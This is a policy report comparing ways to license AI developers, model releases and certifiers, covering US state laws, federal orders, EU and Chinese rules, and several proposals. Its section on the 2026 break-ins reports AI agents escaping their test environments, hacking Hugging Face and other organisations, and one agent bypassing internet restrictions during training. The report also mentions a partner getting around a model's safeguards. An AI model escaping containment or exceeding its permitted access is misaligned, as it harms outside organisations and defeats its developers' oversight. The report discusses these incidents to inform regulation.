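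American regulators of medical devices have begun approving some updates in advance. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, and the original approval then covers them. An AI developer could similarly get permission to fix faults and retrain within stated limits, and would reapply before using a new training method or giving the model access to new tools. Guha and colleagues doubt that a scheme built for devices with one purpose will transfer easily to general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list beforehand.

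Revoking a developer's licence to train does not stop the use of models it has already trained unless the law also covers their use. The regulator that ControlAI proposes could order the developer to delete them, but that would not remove copies held outside the developer's own computers. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

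A complete ban on training could make the remaining models less safe, because developers often fix dangerous faults by training a model further. An owner that loses a reactor licence still has to look after the fuel. Similarly, a sensible revocation order for an AI developer would stop it from training new models but allow it to repair old ones. The order would also need to set a date for switching off the old models, so that hospitals and other customers had time to switch to other systems.

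### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that the law should target large AI developers rather than particular models. Their first reason is that training compute, the usual criterion for deciding which models to regulate, is becoming less suitable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although training it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a Californian bill. Models now also perform better when they have more computing power to think with after training, which a threshold on training compute ignores.

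Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or the computing it used to generate training data with another model. Two states could answer differently, and a developer could choose its accounting to stay just below the limit. Regulating any model that shows dangerous abilities, whatever its training compute, would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

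Their second reason is that some of the risk comes from outside the model. A foreign government could steal a developer's training methods and build its own model. A developer could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Two models that are fairly safe separately could also be dangerous together, for example if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

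AI developers have been compared with banks rather than with drug makers. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through what its maker does next. Bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, a much higher bar than ControlAI's. At $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $14 million to $26 million, so a company could do about 40 to 70 such runs a year before its computing costs reached $1 billion.

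A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to companies that spend far less than $1 billion.

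Regulation can cover a company without requiring it to hold a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. A 2023 bill from US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required "dominant" platform companies, including providers of generative AI, to hold a licence. Guha and colleagues object to the bill's definition of dominance, which was based on sales and number of users, because OpenAI had few users before it released ChatGPT.

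### A developer with no customers

A hypothetical company has 200 employees and spends $2 billion of its investors' money each year on training models. It sells nothing, and its staff use the models to design better ones. The company plans to make its first profits by trading on financial markets.

A rule that applies only when a developer offers a model to the public would never affect this company. ControlAI's training licence would apply to the company's large training runs, but not to a new method that needed less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's law would cover the company from its first year because of what it spends. The company could have to report regularly on any major new abilities it found in its models, released or not, and on how it tested for them.

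The company-level approach therefore passes this test better than the alternatives, at least in deciding whom to regulate. It does less to ensure that the regulator learns the truth. When millions of people use a model, some find faults and talk about them. Only this company's 200 employees see its models, so the regulator would need inspectors with site access or employees willing to report their employer.

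### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now regulate frontier developers. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York passed its RAISE Act later that year. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

Under all three laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In Illinois it must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model. The developer may withhold some details from the public, but Morrison Foerster's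 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it must keep the full version for five years.

Illinois requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from models that only its own staff use, and requires the developer to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days for an ordinary report.

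New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have had to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (both 2026). Illinois also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden, the auditor will examine whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier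 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three questions from the beginning of the report show how far these duties are from a licence:

| Document | Unlawful to operate without it? | Who issues it? | Who can withdraw it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California's SB 53, and the other two laws) | A large developer must publish one, but needs nobody's approval of it | The developer | Only the developer can change it; the state can seek penalties |
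| Registration (New York's RAISE Act) | A large developer must register, but does not have to prove that it is safe | The developer files it with the state | There is no finding of safety to withdraw |
| Annual audit report (Illinois' SB 315, from 2028) | A large developer must have the audit, but need not pass it before training | An auditor that the developer hires | It describes past conduct, so withdrawing it would not stop the developer |

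New York's registration comes closest to a licence in form, because the developer must file with a state office. But the office doesn't judge whether the developer is fit to train a model. A favourable Illinois audit would be much like a certificate for an organisation, with the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer keeps its promises, most of which the developer writes itself.

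Officials in all three states enforce the law mainly by seeking fines after a violation. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The laws count a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so the company with no customers does not qualify. In Illinois it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need the framework, audit or summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must produce. It also would not have to publish reports on its models, because the text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would close this gap.

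### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the environments in which their developers were testing or training them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

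On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

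A licence condition that only told developers to isolate their agents would have changed little, because both companies already thought they had. It would have been more useful to require someone other than the test's designers to check the isolation before the test began. Such a check could well have caught Anthropic's mistake, since a second person often notices a wrong setting. It might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents found a way out that OpenAI's engineers had apparently missed.

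A condition could also have required staff to watch the agents during the test and stop them if they reached an outside system. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the source until a week after the attack ended, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack by then. Faster detection would not have prevented the first break-in, but it might have shortened the attack.

A licence would have had its strongest effect after both companies paused some of their work over the summer, because they decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, just over three weeks before the September incident. A regulator might have allowed the restart on the same day, but OpenAI would first have had to convince someone who wasn't losing money by waiting, as the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had to after its operators fell asleep.

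Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer could lose its licence if its systems were able to escape their designated environments. That would give developers a strong reason to build better barriers, but also a reason to hide an escape that nobody outside had noticed. A regulator would therefore probably learn more if it treated prompt reports leniently and concealment harshly.

An annual audit is unlikely to catch an event that lasts three days. An auditor who watched live tests on one random day of the year would have less than a 1% chance of choosing a day of the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic's faulty settings were in place continuously from mid-April to the end of July, the chance of choosing a day when they were in place would be about 30%, and the auditor would still have to notice them. Auditing records works better, because an auditor could ask who had checked the isolation of each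 test and find that nobody had. That finding would be useful even if no agent had yet escaped.

California's reporting duty under SB 53 was already in force during these incidents, but it may not have applied. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. A licence condition could instead require a report whenever an agent reaches a system it was not supposed to reach.

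### Who would understand the application?

Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator could run a licensing system well. It would need experts to set the criteria, judge applications, notice violations and decide when to revoke a licence, and the government struggles to hire and keep technical staff. Dividing the work among existing agencies would use their knowledge of medicine or finance, but none of them specialises in general-purpose AI.

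Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that a regulator can begin before it has all the expertise it needs. It could start with broad principles, such as requiring systems to be secure, and ask developers to explain how they meet them. Regulators and outside experts would oversee compliance closely while the government urgently hired more staff, and the regulator could gradually turn the principles into detailed rules. This approach resembles the British nuclear licence conditions that require "adequate arrangements".

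The plan assumes that judging a company's safety measures takes less expertise than writing rules for them. This is plausible for security, where a regulator can hire someone to try to break in. It is much less plausible for a developer's claim that its next model won't deceive its testers, because the developer's own researchers may not know how to check. The regulator should perhaps be slow to accept such a claim, but if it can't judge the evidence, it will find it hard to defend a refusal in court.

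Regulating companies instead of models makes the shortage of experts more manageable. A regulator with 50 experts could assign five to each of ten companies, but would have too few to cover thousands of models. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend rotating officials between roles and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry, so that they don't become too friendly with the companies they regulate. The waiting period may make hiring harder, though, since AI experts can earn far more at a developer.

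### Would a licence protect the largest developers?

The other main objection is that licences favour companies that already have them. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market in the United States at $985 million, and they fear heavy requirements for AI would similarly shut out small developers. They also cite evidence that lobbying by doctors' groups makes states more likely to license health professions. AI developers have lobbied too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the Illinois law.

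The drug figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes research that companies would have to do even without a regulator. A company's support for a law does not show that the law is bad, since a developer may sincerely want rules that also bind its rivals. But legislators have good reason to be suspicious when the largest companies help write the requirements. Anthropic was among those who recommended amendments in Illinois, according to Shaw Local.

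The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would do this, as does the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that the rules do cover. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, told Illinois legislators that the audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. This complaint is weak for now, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue won't need an audit. He argued more persuasively that $500 million will no longer be much money as the industry grows.

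A high threshold also leaves a problem for a company that has just grown large enough to compete. Under the Illinois law, it gets at least 90 days to arrange its first audit and can keep training in the meantime. Under a training licence, it would have to wait for permission before its first very large run, while established rivals continued under existing licences. If the review took six months, the rivals could release another model before the newcomer had started. A regulator could reduce the rivals' advantage by setting a firm deadline for deciding first applications and requiring established developers to requalify for each new generation of models.

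## Permission to deploy a model or service

A regulator that has licensed a developer to train a model must still decide whether the developer may release it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this decision is the regulator's last chance to stop the model from spreading.

People who propose controls on release often talk about certifying models. If the law forbids release without a certificate from a public authority, that certificate is in effect a licence, like an airline's air operator's certificate.

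### Salvador's five phases

The "model certification process" in Salvador's *Certified Safe* is a licence of this kind. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration whose approval a developer would need before training or deploying any model above 10^26 FLOP. The process has five phases, with gates between them that the developer can pass only with the regulator's agreement:

1. Ideation. The developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing it intends to use. Smaller models normally drop out here, although the regulator may keep an unusual design in the process.
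2. Before training. A board of officials and independent experts examines the design, the security of the data centres and the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do at each stage of training. If it is satisfied, the regulator authorises training.
3. Training. The developer tests saved copies of the model against its forecast. Meanwhile the two sides write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and plan experiments to show that the model meets them.
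4. Showing and finding compliance. The developer runs the experiments and argues from the results. The regulator has full access to the model and checks the work. If it approves, it issues a "deployment card" listing the conditions under which release is lawful.
5. After deployment. The regulator inspects the developer, collects reports of incidents and helps to retest the model. It can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

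The forecast makes up for having no model to test before training. A developer that overestimates its model's ability has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it risks a pause. For example, the board could stop training if the model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through.

Salvador also proposes that the regulator check for faked results by repeating a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones. If a developer had faked five results out of 100 and the regulator repeated 20 at random, it would find at least one fake about 68% of the time, and one would be enough to cast doubt on the rest.

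The certification basis is much harder to get right. Salvador takes the idea from aviation, where one rule requires a two-engine airliner to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. A test pilot can measure that gradient. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how reliably a model must refuse to help with a biological weapon, or an agreed way to measure whether it is deceiving its testers.

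Salvador wants the requirements to be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but warns that very specific ones can miss important dangers and create an illusion of safety. For now, a regulator would probably have to rely on broad principles and a good deal of judgement.

The scheme would also cover models that only a developer's own staff use, so it would apply to the hypothetical company with no customers. Salvador admits that such a company could deploy a model secretly, and considers this one of the main enforcement problems.

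### The American release controls of June 2026

The United States has no law like this, and until 2026 developers showed their models to the government voluntarily. *Frontier AI national security testing agreements* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models.

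On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

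In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, so the public may wait longer. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

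The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But the government can still use its powers under other laws, and it did so ten days later.

Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

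The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

*US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

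Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the department's export control agency, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

The US Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither the department nor Anthropic explained what technical changes, if any, had led to the approval.

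OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch, and the release began with about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face restrictions this severe.

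OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable letter, so fear of a similar letter can't fully explain the restrictions. Still, a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a rival to switch off its best product. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

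### Licensing without published criteria

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and co-author of the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in effect created involuntary licensing. He adds that he is not speaking for OpenAI. His main complaint is that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until a safety standard existed.

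That prediction was too pessimistic. Commerce approved Fable in under three weeks, a month before the government finished its testing framework. But the approval supports his complaint, because the next developer could not tell from it what to do differently.

The government describes the framework as voluntary and the Fable letter as an ordinary use of export powers against a specific risk. Kessler said such letters don't need review by several departments, as licence applications do.

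The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Fable letter imposed a licence requirement, since giving foreigners access without BIS's permission became unlawful within hours. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 was not a licence requirement in the strict sense, because no law required it, although it may have felt like one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read it while open-source developers were mostly left out, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published.

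There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train its model to pass the test. That risk does not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusal.

The government's testers are also short of money and independence. CAISI, which has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. In this condition, CAISI would struggle to run Salvador's process for even one model.

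By December the administration was also relying on a voluntary accord with six companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those commitments do not require the auditor's approval before a release.

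### What Congress and the industry have proposed

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, including the model's weights. Those who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would only have to take the tests, not pass them, so the requirement is not quite a licence. However, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could lead to a licence.

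Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill of July 2026, would require developers to register a covered model and give the NSA access to it at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would not need the NSA's permission to release the model. They could ignore any guidance the NSA offered and would not have to wait for the agency to finish its tests.

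Under Warner's bill, the fine for withholding access is at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available, or $36.5 million a year. The bill defines covered models by their dangerous abilities rather than their training compute. It would therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model.

Even a short delay can be expensive because, as Ball points out, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a delay of 21 days uses up about 12% of it, 30 days about 16%, and the 90 days in the abandoned draft order about half. The loss is smaller if the government tests the model while the developer is still doing its own checks.

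Senators have also discussed letting courts block a release, as they can already block a merger under American law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials who still object must persuade a judge to stop the merger. A similar rule for AI would make release lawful by default and put the burden of proof on the government. A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but would need technical evidence that the government may not have ready.

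Some developers would prefer an industry-run body. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body whose tests would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

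Hassabis's plan would let the body learn from its mistakes before its tests could block anyone, which is sensible when the tests are immature. But "mandatory" could mean that developers must take the tests or that they must pass them, and only the second would work like a licence. Making the tests mandatory would also require a law, and companies that had supported voluntary tests might lobby against it once their models began to fail.

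### Release rules in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act treats finished AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them differently. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration and attach the CE mark. Companies assess most of these systems themselves, so in ISO/IEC terms the result is a declaration, not a certificate. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, and in assessing products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 or later.

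A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the advance approval of updates to medical devices in the United States.

General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment, but their developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission does not approve the model before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

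China comes closest to licensing releases. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. The filing is more than registration because, in practice, officials review the application and can refuse it. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services.

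Chinese technical guidance from 2024 calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. This system shows that a government can apply written, numerical release criteria to hundreds of services. However, many of the questions concern political content, which is easier to test for than the ability to design a weapon. The filing rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they would not apply to a company with no customers.

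| Rule or proposal | Does the developer need approval before release? | Who could stop the release? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's certification process | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | A new federal regulator | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody, under the order itself | In force |
| "Is-informed" letter, as used for Fable 5 | Yes, for access by foreigners | BIS | Lifted for Fable, but BIS may use it again |
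| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, but it must take part in the tests | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | No, but it must give the NSA 21 days' access | Nobody, if the developer gives access | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
| Court orders | No | A judge, at the government's request | Under discussion in the Senate |
| Hassabis's industry body | Not at first | Depends on the law that makes the tests mandatory | Proposal |
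| EU rules for high-risk systems | Usually only its own assessment | National authorities | Passed, but postponed |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | The European Commission, after release | In force |
| China's filing rules | Yes, for many public services | The Cyberspace Administration | In force |

King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. A new Congress could take up either bill again.

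### Could the United States license releases lawfully?

American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films and set conditions for any replacement. The censor must bear the burden of proof and go to court quickly, and the judge must decide promptly. Salvador's process would fail this test, because the developer has to prove that its model is safe and the regulator never has to go to court. Letting courts block a release would fit these conditions much better.

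Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, an appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights, unlike source code, communicate nothing to a human reader. A model's answers look much more like speech, but in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected.

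Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government has more freedom to regulate what software does than the ideas it expresses. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against websites that distributed a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers would therefore have a better chance in court than one that depended on the political views in its output, as China's does.

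Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. Anthropic had neither in any useful form, since the letter took effect at once and did not specify the danger. The *Administrative Procedure Act*'s notice rule for licences would not have helped, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Act. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to close dangerous mines, partly because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A law on AI releases could likewise allow immediate orders followed by a prompt hearing.

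BIS may also have exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce letter applied to all foreign nationals but cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries. Export law treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable users receive answers to their questions without seeing the weights or source code. BIS had also long treated similar cloud services as outside its rules.

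Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has complained of this. The Harvard essay argues that the reply is weak because export rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

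A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised these questions, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so BIS would take a risk by relying on this theory again. Congress could remove that problem by passing a law that clearly covers releases, but the objections about speech and due process would remain.

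### Would licensing the building avoid the speech problem?

Licensing data centres mostly avoids First Amendment problems, as long as the licence really is about the building. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the law behind it had nothing to do with books. A security licence for every data centre above a certain size, regardless of what it computes, would be similar.

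The government can't avoid constitutional limits merely by regulating equipment, though. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A licence needed only by data centres that train chatbots might look like that tax. The resemblance would be stronger if a regulator could withhold the licence over what the chatbot might tell people.

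ControlAI's compute licence, which depends on a site's capacity, is probably easier to defend in court than its licence for large training runs. But it is the least useful licence for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards are good enough for the public.

### Concentrated power and irreversible harm

Ball accepts that advanced models could cause a catastrophe, but thinks bad outcomes are more likely if only a few organisations can use the best ones. Those organisations, including the government, would probably already be powerful, and the public could not see what they were doing. He also argues that developers need many ordinary users to find faults in their safeguards, and that investors won't build data centres costing $100 billion to serve a hundred approved companies.

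The case for acting before release is that some harms can't be compensated. A court can order a developer to pay for a faulty product, but no developer could pay for the damage of a pandemic or compensate the people it killed. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters companies much less from risking a huge disaster than from risking a moderate one. In an influential 1984 paper, the economist Steven Shavell gave this as a reason to prefer safety rules to liability, but he also noted that companies often understand their risks better than regulators do, which favors liability.

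Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different powers. The danger of irreversible harm justifies letting officials stop a release, but not letting them choose a developer's customers, which is the power that should worry Ball most. Altman made the same distinction when he said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

The distinction is hard to maintain for a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone but useful to some. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, it makes sense to let hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems before criminals get access, but somebody has to decide who gets it first. Published criteria, an expiry date for each restriction and a right of appeal would make that choice harder to abuse. None of these safeguards were publicly visible in the controls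 on GPT-5.6.

The need for permission before release also depends on whether the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, so for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a power to suspend it quickly can replace some of the checks before release. It can't replace all of them, because a user might need only one afternoon to get instructions for a weapon. Once a developer publishes the weights, the government cannot recall them. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore strongest for open-weight models, whose developers had the least say in the framework the government wrote in 2026.

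## Who licenses or accredits the certifiers and test laboratories

A government without enough experts to check AI developers can authorise private bodies to do so, and then check those bodies itself. The British government does this for the MOT test by authorising garages to inspect cars. In American proposals for AI, the private body is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

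When officials oversee certifiers and the certifiers check the models, officials have to judge a handful of certifiers instead of every new model. But certifiers usually get their money from the companies they check, so officials need to know whether a certifier is honest as well as competent.

### Ball's market for private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out a detailed version of this idea a year before he criticised the White House's release controls. It works as follows:

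1. A legislature creates a commission. Its members include the heads of technical agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and outsiders whom Congress and the president appoint.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry. Ideally it licenses several.
3. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards and decides how to check them.
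4. A developer can choose one of these bodies and apply for a certificate. The body then audits the developer once a year.
5. As long as the developer is certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection. The commission can revoke the private body's own licence if the body was negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

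Ball wants several private bodies to compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking developers. The commission would judge whether an applicant was technically able to do the job, and would have no broad power to write its own rules.

Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that revoking a body's licence would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. If two developers used the same lax body and one caused a disaster, the other would lose its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid that body.

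Ball calls revoking a private body's licence a "blunt instrument", and the commission might be afraid to do it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, which left four large firms to audit most big American companies. A few years later, prosecutors investigated one of the four, KPMG, but settled, and many observers thought they were afraid of leaving only three. A commission with three private bodies would face the same problem, and revoking one licence would also expose several developers that had done nothing wrong.

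The protection from lawsuits is itself controversial. Ball defends it by comparing AI to the telephone, since someone cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company. He also worries that without the protection, juries with no technical knowledge would set the first real safety standards. But removing the threat of lawsuits makes a developer less careful unless the certifier's standards are at least as demanding as those the courts would have applied. Ball suggests some weaker versions, such as full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

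The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have shielded OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The hypothetical company with no customers has no reason to apply for a certificate, because it has no users who could misuse its models.

### California's two laws

California came close to adopting the protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given developers immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model and had the state's attorney general designate the certifiers. The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker.

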